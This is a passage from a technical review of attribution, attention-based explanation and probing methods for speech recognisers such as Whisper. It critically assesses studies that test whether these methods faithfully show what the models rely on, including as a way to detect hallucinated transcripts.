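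Random noise is an alternative baseline, and averaging over several samples reduces the effect of any one sample. But noise is also unlike most training data, and it isn't neutral, since one of the sound classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested usually labelled it as white noise. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the quality of a map. In a test on 500 images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the quality of integrated-gradients maps at 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average image and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input, where higher is better. The figures may differ for speech, but an investigator can repeat the calculation with two or three baselines to see which parts of a map remain.

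A map can also start from a layer inside the network. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) applied integrated gradients to an encoder's vectors to find out whether detectors of synthetic speech respond to traces of synthesis or to noise from the recording channel. Such a map explains only the part of the model after that layer, so researchers still have to match a high-scoring vector to a sound.

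Integrated gradients and similar methods need several passes through the model, which may not be worth the extra computation. Zeyer and colleagues found that these methods located words no better than a single gradient, though they did not report the numbers.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. *AudioMNIST* (2018) applied it to classifiers of spoken digits. In its basic form, input i receives from unit j

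R(i←j) = xᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢwⱼᵢ is the contribution of input i, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, and one backward pass is enough to compute it.

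Attention layers need their own rules. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention layer multiplies two things that both depend on the input: the attention weights and the vectors they apply to. A rule must divide the relevance between them, and a common one gives half to each. For years, programmers had to write new code for each new design. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead defined rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which cover nearly every step in 15 designs, including Whisper. Their software runs on Whisper, but they tested faithfulness on image and text models, so their results don't show how accurate its maps are for Whisper.

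An early comparison on speech recognition gives some reason for caution, because three explanation methods disagreed about the same model. In *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022) applied plain gradients, LRP and Shapley values to DeepSpeech, using 360 clips from Common Voice. They explained the letter the network assigned to each moment, before a separate language model turned the letters into text, which is simpler than explaining a transcript. DeepSpeech represents each moment with 26 coefficients that summarise the shape of the spectrum. Plain gradients gave the highest scores to the lowest and some of the highest coefficients, LRP gave them to the lowest ten, and Shapley values spread the scores almost evenly.

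The three methods measure somewhat different things. A gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, for instance, while LRP divides up the score. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove any of them wrong, but someone who saw only one map would have drawn a conclusion about what DeepSpeech uses that depended on the method. Markert and colleagues leaned towards LRP because it was fast and detailed. They also warned that its results may depend heavily on ε, and that no one knows the true explanation to compare the maps with.

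### Which sounds a recogniser uses

Phonetics offers a partial check, because researchers know which features of a sound let people identify it. *Echoes of Phonetics* compared these features with explanation maps for a recogniser. The maps came from SPES, which uses masking, so this evidence doesn't directly test gradients.

The recogniser had 113 million parameters and a Conformer encoder, a Transformer variant that also combines neighbouring frames directly. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read American English with the start and end of every speech sound marked. Seven speakers read each of 450 sentences, and the researchers kept the 2,191 recordings that the recogniser transcribed without error. They then checked how often the frequency of a known cue was among the top 3% of points on the map for the word.

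| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels: first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Vowels: second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels: third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Vowels: fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh": strongest frequency | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| "s": strongest frequency | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| "f": strongest frequency | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| "t": strongest frequency of the burst | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| "p": strongest frequency of the burst | 22.1% | 22.0% |

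People identify vowels mainly by the first two formants, and these also scored highest for the recogniser. High-scoring points covered almost the whole duration of a vowel. For plosives such as "t" and "p", made by blocking the air and then releasing it, the release mattered more than the near-silent closure before it. Among fricatives, or hissing sounds, "sh" and "s" have energy concentrated at particular frequencies, while the energy of "f" is spread out, with no clear peak for a recogniser to use.

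Part of this agreement may come from loudness. Formants and spectral peaks are by definition high in energy, and SPES cuts the spectrogram into patches of similar energy. A map that marked only the loudest points might match many of the same cues, but the study doesn't compare SPES with one. Loudness can't account for everything, though, because the peak of an "f" is also the loudest frequency at that moment but seldom made the top 3%.

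For most vowels, the first two formants matched less often in women's speech. The researchers suggest checking whether this is related to differences in accuracy between men and women, but they did not check this themselves. Because they left out every recording with an error, the study describes how the recogniser succeeds. It can't show why a recogniser writes "cot" for "caught", although the two vowels differ mainly in the first two formants. The researchers expect similar results for other models and languages but tested only one of each.

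### Cross-attention as a ready-made explanation

A Whisper-style decoder already produces something that looks like a saliency map. Before writing a token, each cross-attention head compares a vector q from the decoder with a vector kₜ from each encoder position t, and converts the results into weights:

aₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all positions. The weights add up to 1. If a head puts most of its weight for "apple" on the last 20 positions of the sentence, the model may have written the word because of those 400 milliseconds. The weights require no extra computation, and widely used software takes word timings from them.

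That reading is doubtful for three reasons. The weights apply to encoder vectors, each of which may already contain information from elsewhere in the recording, an effect called context mixing. A large weight on a vector doesn't guarantee that the rest of the decoder uses that vector's information. A model has many heads in many layers, and their largest weights often fall on different vectors.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues measured the problem in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They trained an English recogniser with 125 million parameters and used two sizes of FAMA, an open model that transcribes and translates English and Italian. They compared the attention weights for European Parliament speeches with two maps made by masking. One was a SPES map of the audio, reduced to a single value per time step. The other came from blanking out encoder vectors, which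 bypasses context mixing. The table gives the correlation for speech recognition, with attention averaged over all heads and layers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model and language | Attention and audio map | Attention and encoder map |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, English | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| FAMA, 474 million, English | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| FAMA, 878 million, English | 0.62 | 0.72 |
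| FAMA, 474 million, Italian | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| FAMA, 878 million, Italian | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Attention correlates better with the encoder map than with the audio map in every row, as expected if the encoder moves information between positions. Single heads correlated much less well than averages over heads. In the smallest model, their correlations with the audio map ranged from about zero to 0.52.

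Papi and colleagues conclude that attention captures about half of the relevance of the input, and at best 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's vectors. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, and the lowest values come from translation. A correlation of 0.63 does not mean that attention explains 63% of the relevance. Correlations are usually squared to express them as shares, which would give 24% to 40% for the audio and 27% to 57% for the encoder.

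Even the squared figures don't measure how much of the true explanation attention captures, because the reference, SPES, is itself an attribution method. If a SPES map is wrong somewhere, attention that is correct there gets a lower score. The researchers acknowledge this and call SPES a "silver reference" because a true explanation is unavailable. SPES does have strong deletion scores on these models.

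Their own deletion test is easier to interpret because it checks each map against the model. For the smallest recogniser, removing the moments that attention ranked highest gave a score of 41.2, where higher is better. The SPES map scored 52.9 when reduced to time alone and 91.3 in full. The fair comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, because attention weights contain no frequency information and discarding frequency accounts for most of the gap to 91.3.

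The good word timings that Zeyer and colleagues got from Whisper's attention are consistent with this. They averaged the eight heads that best matched known word boundaries, and finding where a word occurs is easier than finding everything that influenced it. Averaged attention is probably good enough for an investigator who wants to replay the audio behind a suspicious word, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model chose that word. Better evidence takes much longer to compute. The SPES maps took 27 hours for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest, whereas transcription with attention took minutes.

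### Combining attention with gradients

Ranjan and colleagues tried to improve attention as an explanation with a method called LEAF-X, which they tested on Whisper Large v3 and Canary-Qwen. Canary-Qwen has no cross-attention, so for that model LEAF-X uses the attention from each text token to the audio vectors in the language model's input.

LEAF-X first gives more influence to heads that concentrate on a few moments. It measures how spread out a head's weights are by their entropy, H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ, and gives the head the weight

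w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

where T is the number of audio positions and τ is a setting that worked best at 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 1,500 of Whisper's positions gets a weight of 0. One that spreads it evenly over 15 positions gets 0.63, and one that attends to a single position gets 1. This favours focused heads whether or not they focus on anything relevant, and some heads habitually put their weight on the first or last position.

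The second step, rollout, carries the scores from layer to layer to account for information that reaches a token through several layers. LEAF-X can also multiply each attention weight by the size of its gradient, so that a weight counts for little if changing it would barely affect the token's probability.

An optional last step weights the layers by ablation. The software bypasses each layer's attention from audio to text, one layer at a time, and measures how much less probable the token becomes. If bypassing one layer raises the loss (the negative log-probability) by 0.3, another by 0.1 and the rest not at all, the final map gives those two layers weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This takes up to one extra run per layer for each token.

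Ranjan and colleagues tested Whisper on audiobooks and Canary-Qwen on TED talks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Whisper and the second for Canary-Qwen. SaCo is an earlier method that also combines attention with gradients.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the spoken word (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
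| Raw attention | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| SaCo | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

The paper's definition of the deletion score conflicts with how it reads the results. The formula measures the drop in the token's log-probability after removing the highest-scoring audio, so a faithful map should score high, yet the paper treats lower scores as better. Taken literally, the formula would make LEAF-X the least faithful of the eight methods tested. More likely, the published numbers measure the confidence that remains after removal, for which lower is better. Infidelity, the mismatch between a map's scores and the model's response to random changes, supports this reading because it is clearly better when low and ranks all eight methods in the same order as the deletion column.

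The scale is unclear too. The paper describes its values as min-max normalised across the methods compared, which would set the lowest value in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. Neither number appears in the results, where the deletion scores for Whisper, for example, run from 0.45 to 0.72. The minimum and maximum may have come from individual recordings or been fixed in advance. Without them, a reader can't convert a difference of 0.06 into a change in probability, and percentage improvements mean little because the zero point is arbitrary.

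The abstract nonetheless claims "32% improved faithfulness" and 35% to 39% stronger locality and sparsity. The latter range matches LEAF-X's gain in sparsity over integrated gradients, one of the weaker competitors. The gain over SaCo is 3% or less, and LEAF-X favours concentrated maps by design, as the paper acknowledges. LEAF-X leads SaCo by 0.06 in deletion on Whisper, which is within or close to the stated variation between runs of 0.03 to 0.07. Its lead in stability is more convincing because the variation there is at most 0.03.

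The ablation step seems to add little. Removing it raised the deletion score on Whisper from 0.45 to 0.48, so a user short of computing time could reasonably skip it. Removing the entropy weighting raised the score to 0.57, about the same as for raw attention.

Zeyer and colleagues' word timings give another reason for caution with Canary-Qwen. Attention misplaced that model's word boundaries by 211 milliseconds on average, about twice the gradient's error. LEAF-X also uses gradients, which may compensate, but the two papers measured timing differently and neither compared its method with the other's.

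Ranjan and colleagues report that maps of hallucinated words tend to be diffuse, and suggest treating a diffuse map as a warning. Such a warning would be useful to a clinic, but they give only examples and don't report how many hallucinations it would catch or how many correct words it would flag. The entropy weighting may even weaken this warning, because it discounts the heads whose attention is spread out.

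The paper also lists its lack of a user study as a limitation. One proposed use is to let a medical transcription reviewer check whether the audio supports a drug name in the transcript, but the reviewer could also do that by replaying the recording.

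## Testing whether attributions can be trusted

A typist can check a doubtful drug name by replaying the recording, but a saliency map is harder to check because it is a claim about what the recogniser relied on, and there is usually no record of that. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, attribute the difficulty to context. A recogniser may write "apple" because the earlier words made it likely, so even knowing exactly where the word occurs in the audio doesn't fully explain the output.

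Asking people to rate attribution maps doesn't show whether the maps can be trusted. Wu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, describes user studies as subjective and hard to reproduce. They also measure plausibility, because raters can't see what the network relied on and can only judge whether a map looks reasonable. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which can expose a bad method but can't prove that a map is correct.

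### Known timing

The TIMIT recordings, also used in *Echoes of Phonetics*, come with expert labels for every sound. Wu and colleagues used them to test LIME on a phoneme recogniser, which outputs phonemes instead of words. They built the recogniser with Kaldi, a toolkit that predates Whisper, and explained its output for one sentence that all 630 speakers had read.

For each phoneme in the output, they silenced random segments of the audio, recorded whether the model still recognized the phoneme, and used LIME to rank the segments by importance. They then checked whether the segment the experts had marked for that phoneme ranked at or near the top.

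Plain LIME masked segments anywhere in the recording. Two variants, LIME-WS and LIME-TS, masked only segments inside a sliding window, because distant sounds seldom affect a phoneme. LIME-WS used TIMIT's own segments, which last 78 milliseconds on average. LIME-TS cut the audio into 70-millisecond slices, so it also works on recordings without marked segments.

| Ranking method | True segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
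|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random order of LIME-TS slices | 3% | 12% | 16% |

All three methods did far better than chance. LIME-TS's lead is less certain, because Wu and colleagues counted a success if any slice overlapping the true segment ranked highly. They acknowledge that this rule made it easier for LIME-TS to score highly, and say that nearly 40% of the true segments overlapped more than one slice. That share looks low, since the average segment is longer than a 70-millisecond slice, so the rule may have helped LIME-TS more than they suggest.

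They also describe the window inconsistently. The introduction places it around the phoneme under study, but the description of the procedure has it slide across the whole recording. If the software used the phoneme's position to place the window, LIME was given part of the answer in advance, and a random ranking of the whole recording is too weak a baseline.

Success on this task doesn't show that LIME works on Whisper. A phoneme depends mainly on its own sound and a few neighbours, whereas a word in Whisper's output can depend on distant sounds and earlier words. A windowed method never masks two distant passages together, so if either passage alone could support a word, the method would miss the word's dependence on them.

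Finding the right segment doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, even for the phoneme recogniser. Standard software can align a known phoneme string with a recording without running the recogniser, so it would score highly on this test even though its output contains no information about what the recogniser used. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Speakers begin to form a "d" during the vowel before it, so that vowel contains evidence of the "d". If the recogniser relied mostly on the vowel, a faithful ranking would put the vowel first, and the test would mark it wrong.

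The scores for men and women have the same ambiguity. LIME-WS ranked the true segment first for 50% of men's phonemes and 43% of women's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the recogniser captures men's speech better because 70% of TIMIT's speakers are men. But in that case, the recogniser may rely on different sounds when a woman speaks, and LIME would be correctly reporting that difference despite its lower score.

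They also used the rankings to study an error in which the recogniser wrote the vowel of "too" for the vowel of "her". The error occurred at two places in the sentence, with 64% of the women's errors at the first, compared with 47% of the men's. A developer could use this difference to choose training recordings, but counting where the errors occurred gives the same percentages without any attribution.

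### Repetition on similar models

Shen and colleagues tested reliability instead, which doesn't require a correct answer. They started from wav2vec2, a speech network trained on unlabelled audio, and fine-tuned it nine times for each of three classification tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, and the intent of a spoken command (its action, object and location). None of these models produces a transcript, so the results are only indirect evidence about speech recognition.

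Their measure, inter-seed agreement, compares the highest-scoring 20% of each map:

ISA = (1/N) · Σₙ |top(Aᵢ)ₙ ∩ top(Aⱼ)ₙ| / |top(Aᵢ)ₙ|

Here top(Aᵢ)ₙ is the set of highest-scoring pieces of recording n for model i, and N is the number of recordings. Suppose two models classify the apple sentence, which is cut into 15 slices, so the top 20% is three slices. If the top slices are 11, 12 and 13 in the first model's map and 3, 12 and 13 in the second's, the maps share two of three. If they share one of three on a second recording, the agreement over both recordings is (2/3 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.5. Random maps would have an agreement of about 0.2. Nine seeds give 36 pairs of models to compare.

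Agreement was low when the maps were detailed, staying below 0.6 for most combinations of method, task and input. LIME, which masked the waveform in 10-millisecond pieces, was usually little better than chance. Integrated gradients did best but stayed below 0.5 on most tasks. Its highest result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, with a wide spread between pairs. Combining the scores within each word, which Shen and colleagues expected to even out small differences, didn't raise agreement on the command tasks above 0.6.

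Masking whole words from the start gave much higher agreement on the command tasks, probably because the answer depends on particular words. In a five-word command such as "turn on the kitchen lights", the top 20% is a single word, and models that recognise the command must largely rely on "kitchen" to identify the room. The same approach gave no consistent improvement for gender or speaker identity, where the evidence is spread across the whole recording.

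These results are evidence against the attribution methods only if the nine models use the same cues. Shen and colleagues assume they do, and support the assumption by showing that the models behave alike. They report the models' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Task | Accuracy | Kappa, all recordings | Kappa, recordings that at least one model got wrong |
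|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker's identity | 99.0% | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Command: action | 99.8% (whole command) | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Command: object | 99.8% (whole command) | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Command: location | 99.8% (whole command) | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The high kappas add little information, since models that are almost always right must almost always agree. The last column is more informative but is based on little data. For gender, the nine models were 99.9% accurate on about 2,400 test recordings, so together they can't have misclassified more than a few dozen. More importantly, models can give the same answer from different evidence. One model could identify gender from pitch and another from formants, and they might agree on every recording even though correct maps of the two should differ.

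Some of the evidence does point to the methods. Every method explained the same nine models, yet LIME's explanations agreed much less across models than those of integrated gradients, so LIME probably missed cues the models shared. But integrated gradients may have agreed more because, with a silent baseline, it tends to give loud passages large scores whatever the model has learned. The comparison with randomly shuffled maps doesn't correct for this.

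For someone investigating a single deployed recogniser, repeating the method on the same model with new random masks is a more relevant check than agreement between seeds. The deployed copy's map is no less useful if another copy would have relied on different sounds. Repeating the method with new masks tests LIME and SPES, but a plain gradient gives the same map every time, so its repeatability is not evidence in its favour.

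### Removing the highlighted sound

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they check a map against the model's own behaviour. If the highlighted sounds mattered, removing them should make the transcript worse. But removal also creates audio unlike anything in the training data. A spectrogram full of holes might cause recognition errors even if every important sound were still there, so a rise in WER may not mean that the removed sounds mattered.

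Fucci and colleagues reply that masking doesn't give their recogniser unfamiliar input, because SpecAugment, which added gaps to its training recordings, also sets points to zero. This is a good argument about the value that replaces the sound, but it doesn't cover the pattern of the gaps. SpecAugment removes stretches of time and bands of frequency, whereas SPES masks small, irregular patches, about 375 in each run on the apple sentence at its middle level of detail.

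Two of the sound classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested differed only in whether training had included SpecAugment, so comparing them shows how much such training helps. The classifier trained with SpecAugment was more stable under zero masks, but hardly more stable under masks of average energy or noise. It also labelled a completely blank input "music", whereas the other labelled it "silence". These models don't transcribe speech, but they show that training a model with gaps doesn't make it treat a gap as missing information.

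García-Peguinho and colleagues cite image research in which a model could infer the right label from the outline of the removed area. SPES may be open to a similar effect, since its patches follow the formants. Deleting a vowel would leave a hole in the shape of that vowel, which a recogniser could in principle use to identify it. The deletion test would then underestimate how much the vowel mattered.

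Comparing methods under the same test removes some of these problems, because the test deletes the same amount of sound for every method, but the shape of the deleted regions can still affect the result. Deleting scattered points leaves small holes that the recogniser can fill from the surroundings, while deleting compact patches removes whole features. Part of SPES's lead over masking individual points may therefore come from this difference in shape. A test also favours methods that fill gaps the same way it does, so García-Peguinho and colleagues decided not to measure faithfulness.

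An insertion test does the reverse, starting from masked audio and restoring the highest-scoring parts first. Ranjan and colleagues used both tests on LEAF-X and call the results proxy evidence, not proof that the highlighted audio was sufficient by itself. Insertion has a drawback for Whisper, which can output text that nobody spoke when the audio contains little or no speech.

Another option is to remove the highlighted sounds from the training recordings, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The model has then been trained on recordings with gaps, but Wu and colleagues note that retraining takes a very large amount of computation. It also produces a different model. If the original relied on the first half of a vowel, the new one may learn to use the second half and lose no accuracy, even though the map of the original was correct.

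Developers could avoid the problem by training a model to handle missing information from the beginning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for text. During training, their model often received a marker in place of a word, so replacing a word with the marker later gives it a familiar kind of input. They work at Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, and so have a stake in the comparison with post-hoc methods. Their approach doesn't help a hospital that already uses a recogniser.

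Even without strange inputs, removal tests can give conflicting results for the same map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics of such methods, distinguishes several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops when the highlighted parts are removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those parts remain. Suppose the model can recognize "apple" from either half of the vowel, and a map highlights only the first half. The map passes the sufficiency test because the model still recognizes the word from that half alone, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the model also recognizes the word when that half is removed.

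A third measure is whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the recording and its output for the baseline. Integrated gradients passes by design, even when a silent baseline causes it to miss the pause that led Whisper to output a sentence nobody spoke.

### General limits of attribution

Research on images and text has produced further tests and some mathematical limits. The simplest test is to replace some of the model's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. Shen and colleagues cite Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who found that many methods that pass scores backwards through a network produce maps that don't depend on the weights of its later layers.

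Whisper's decoder chooses between "fifty" and "fifteen", so a map that ignored the decoder's later layers might look much the same for both words. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes scores backwards through the layers and could have this problem, so anyone using it on a recogniser should first check that its maps change when the model's weights are randomised. A recogniser with random weights produces gibberish, but the investigator can keep the original tokens fixed and compute the map for "fifty" again. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

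Methods also disagree about the same model, as they did in the DeepSpeech study by Markert and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite another example, a comparison of three methods on a model that classifies breast cancer images. The methods highlighted different areas, some of which contained neither the breast nor the tumour. Such a map could be the faithful one if the model had learned to use the background, even though it looks wrong to a doctor.

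*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a study of text models, uses disagreement more carefully. It tests whether explanations tend to favour certain words or positions, comparing several methods on one model and one method across models trained with different seeds. If a preference came only from the model, every method should show it. The methods differed, so at least some add preferences of their own. For speech, an investigator could look for a preference for loud passages, for example by checking whether an attribution map of a trained recogniser resembles one of the same network with random weights.

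The strongest negative result is a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim. Shen and colleagues report that, under this theorem, methods such as integrated gradients may do no better than random guessing at identifying how a model depends on a feature. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions.

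For example, suppose v is the volume of a vowel, from 0 in silence to 1 in the recording. One model's score for "apple" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as v increases. Another's rises to 1.2 when v is 0.9, then falls back to 1. With v as the only input, the integrated gradient is the total change in score, F(1) − F(0), which is 1 for both models. The attribution therefore can't distinguish them, even though making the vowel slightly louder would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

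The theorem applies to speech recognisers too, provided the attribution method has both properties. Shapley values have both, but the theorem doesn't cover SPES scores because they don't add up to any particular total. Even for the methods it covers, the theorem concerns only what the scores guarantee in general, so a map may still be useful for a particular model. But without that guarantee, an investigator who wants to know whether louder speech would help should change the volume and rerun the recogniser instead of inferring the answer from a map.

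### Explanations in phonemes and words

Attribution maps are hard to read, so some researchers convert them into terms that people understand. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) did this for synthetic speech detection, a task related to speech recognition, in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*. They used Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's outputs with gradients, to score each moment of a recording. They then transcribed the audio with Whisper, found the phoneme boundaries with other software, and averaged the scores within each phoneme.

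Taylor and colleagues found that, for the vowel in "go", the kind of synthesis accounted for up to 13.5% of the variation in importance scores. The scores therefore vary systematically, but this doesn't show that the detector relied on the vowel. Taylor and colleagues say that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes and that a highlighted phoneme may only accompany the real cue. They leave the obvious test, removing individual phonemes, to future work. The detector also uses an encoder that mixes information across time, so a high score during a vowel may reflect a sound elsewhere. Errors in the transcript or the phoneme boundaries would add to the uncertainty.

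A fluent written explanation can be even more convincing. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether two recordings have the same speaker and writes a report comparing the voices. Software measures 18 properties of each recording, such as average pitch and background noise, and gives them to a language model as text. In a test on 600 pairs of recordings, 82% of the numbers in the reports matched the measurements.

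They then tested whether the reports discussed the evidence behind each decision. They trained probes to find directions in the speaker vectors that correspond to properties such as pitch range or breathiness, and used gradients to estimate how sensitive the verdict was to each. The reports mentioned 52.3% of the three properties that mattered most for their own pair, and 49.6% of the top three for a randomly chosen other pair. So the reports described the voices fairly accurately, but they matched the evidence behind their own decision only slightly better than the evidence behind a different one.

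Naming the three most important properties in the prompt made no difference. In 79% of cases, the new report discussed exactly the same properties as the old one, which suggests the model had learned a template from its training reports.

This comparison has its own weakness, because it used gradients to judge relevance. Baali and colleagues acknowledge that they measured sensitivity without intervening on the properties. They also measured sensitivity only through the speaker vectors, although the language model receives the measurements as text and might use them in that form. More direct evidence would come from changing one measurement in the text, such as average pitch, and checking whether the verdict changes.

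## Reading information from the network's layers

An investigator with a model's weights can also examine the activations the model computes between receiving the sound and producing the text. A probe uses one layer's activations to detect a property such as a noisy background. A "lens" converts an intermediate layer's activations into words.

### How a probe works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Whisper's encoder contains information about background noise. They collect 2,000 recordings, label each one "quiet" or "noisy", run Whisper on all of them without changing its weights, and save the output of one layer. For the apple sentence this gives about 75 vectors, which they average into a single vector h of 1,280 numbers. A linear probe then computes a score for each label:

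scores = Wh + b

W has a row of 1,280 weights for each label, and b adds one number to each label's score. In a two-dimensional example, h is (2, 1), b is zero, and the weights are (0.5, 0.3) for "noisy" and (−0.2, 0.4) for "quiet". The scores are 1.3 for "noisy" and 0 for "quiet", so the probe predicts "noisy".

Software adjusts W and b until the answers fit the labels on most of the recordings. The investigator measures accuracy on the recordings set aside for testing, then repeats this for each of the other layers. A high test score means that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer. Researchers call such information linearly decodable.

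### Speakers, accents and noise

Glazer and colleagues trained such probes on Whisper Large v3, whose encoder and decoder have 32 layers each. They averaged the encoder's activations over time and used the decoder's activations at the token that ends the transcript.

| Property | Recordings | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2,000 training, 500 test | Encoder 25 | 94.6% |
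| Accent (Indian, New Zealand, South African, Welsh Valleys) | 2,400 training, 337 test | Encoder 22 | 97.0% |
| "Clean" or "other" part of LibriSpeech | Development sets for training, test sets for testing | Encoder 27 | 90.0% |
| Perfect or bad transcript, LibriSpeech | 150 perfect, 200 bad | Decoder 22 | 93.4% |
| Perfect or bad transcript, Common Voice | Same design | Decoder 22 | 88.1% |
| Speech or no speech | 400 of each | Decoder 10 to 28 | 100% |

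The gender result looks sound, but it depends on a small number of voices. The 500 test recordings come from a part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, that has 40 readers, none of whom appear in the training part. Each reader contributed about 12 recordings on average, so two or three unusual voices could account for the probe's 27 errors.

Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio to state the speaker's gender, and 87.8% of its answers were correct, seven points below the probe's accuracy. They interpret this gap as a sign that the model encodes more information than appears in its answers. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples of this task, which could explain the difference.

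The accent figure is less certain. Glazer and colleagues repeat the 97.0% in the peer-reviewed version, published in March 2026, but in the preprint's table of results by layer, accuracy never exceeds 82.5%. The table omits layer 22, but a jump to 97.0% there would be odd, given 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Every accent's score in the table is also an even percentage, which would fit 50 test recordings per accent better than the 337 in the text. The two results probably come from different tests. Both are far above the 25% expected from guessing, but 80% seems the safer estimate. The paper also doesn't report whether the probe was trained on recordings of the test speakers. If it was, it may partly have learned to recognize individual voices.

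The 90.0% for "clean" against "other" may have little to do with noise. Glazer and colleagues describe the "other" recordings as "noisy or challenging", but LibriSpeech's creators sorted readers by how many errors an older recogniser made on their speech. An unfamiliar accent could therefore put a reader in "other" as easily as a poor microphone could. To test for noise itself, an investigator could add the refrigerator's hum to half of the clean recordings and train a probe to identify those recordings.

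Another set of probes tested for meaning. Glazer and colleagues synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, tools and countries, and trained a probe to separate each pair of categories. Average accuracy rose through the upper encoder layers to 85.6% in the last one. They conclude that the encoder represents what words mean as well as how they sound. Sound might explain part of the result, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category to separate. The paper lists 11 categories, which would make 55 pairs, but reports 66 in one place and 47 in another.

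### Bad transcripts and missing speech

The 93.4% result for bad transcripts matters most to a clinic, and Glazer and colleagues present this as a way to predict hallucinations. They took 150 LibriSpeech recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and the 200 with the highest WER, then trained the probe on 70% of them and tested it on the other 30%.

The paper describes this as 400 recordings, although 150 and 200 make 350. Most of the published scores fit neither total, but they do fit 300 recordings, with 210 for training and 90 for testing. For example, 62.2% is 56 out of 90. In that case, the best layer, layer 22, got 84 of 90 transcripts right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Layer 28 got only one fewer right, so there is little reason to prefer layer 22.

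The test is also easy because it includes only perfect transcripts and the worst ones, while a clinic's doubtful transcripts would mostly fall in between. All the recordings come from the same 40 readers, so unless the researchers split them by reader, the probe was trained on most of the test voices. If Whisper's worst transcripts belonged mainly to a few readers, a probe that identified those readers would score well. Accuracy was lower on Common Voice, which has many more speakers.

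High WER is a poor measure of hallucination. If Whisper misspells one name in a four-word sentence, the WER is 25%, even though it invented nothing. Eight invented words after 100 correct ones give a WER of only 8%. The "bad" group in this test therefore probably contained many ordinary transcription errors. Glazer and colleagues don't report how many of its transcripts contained invented text.

For Qwen2-Audio, the same kind of probe reached 70.2% on LibriSpeech and 83.6% on Common Voice. The researchers picked each model's best and worst transcripts, so the results for the two models come from different recordings. Still, 70.2% is weak when guessing would give about 50%, and a method that works on Whisper may not work on a recogniser that uses a language model as its decoder.

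The perfect score for separating speech from non-speech is less impressive than it looks. The speech came from three collections of recordings and the non-speech from three others plus synthetic white noise, so the classifier could have used differences between the collections. Glazer and colleagues made the task harder by concentrating on noises that Whisper had turned into coherent words. But Whisper often writes stock phrases for such sounds, and the activations at the end of a transcript reflect the preceding text, so a classifier given only the text might have done nearly as well.

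None of these recordings mixed speech with a long pause either. When Whisper added instructions about softened butter to a remark about bread, the speaker had said most of the sentence, so "speech" would have been the right label for the recording as a whole.

### Hallucinations in ordinary speech

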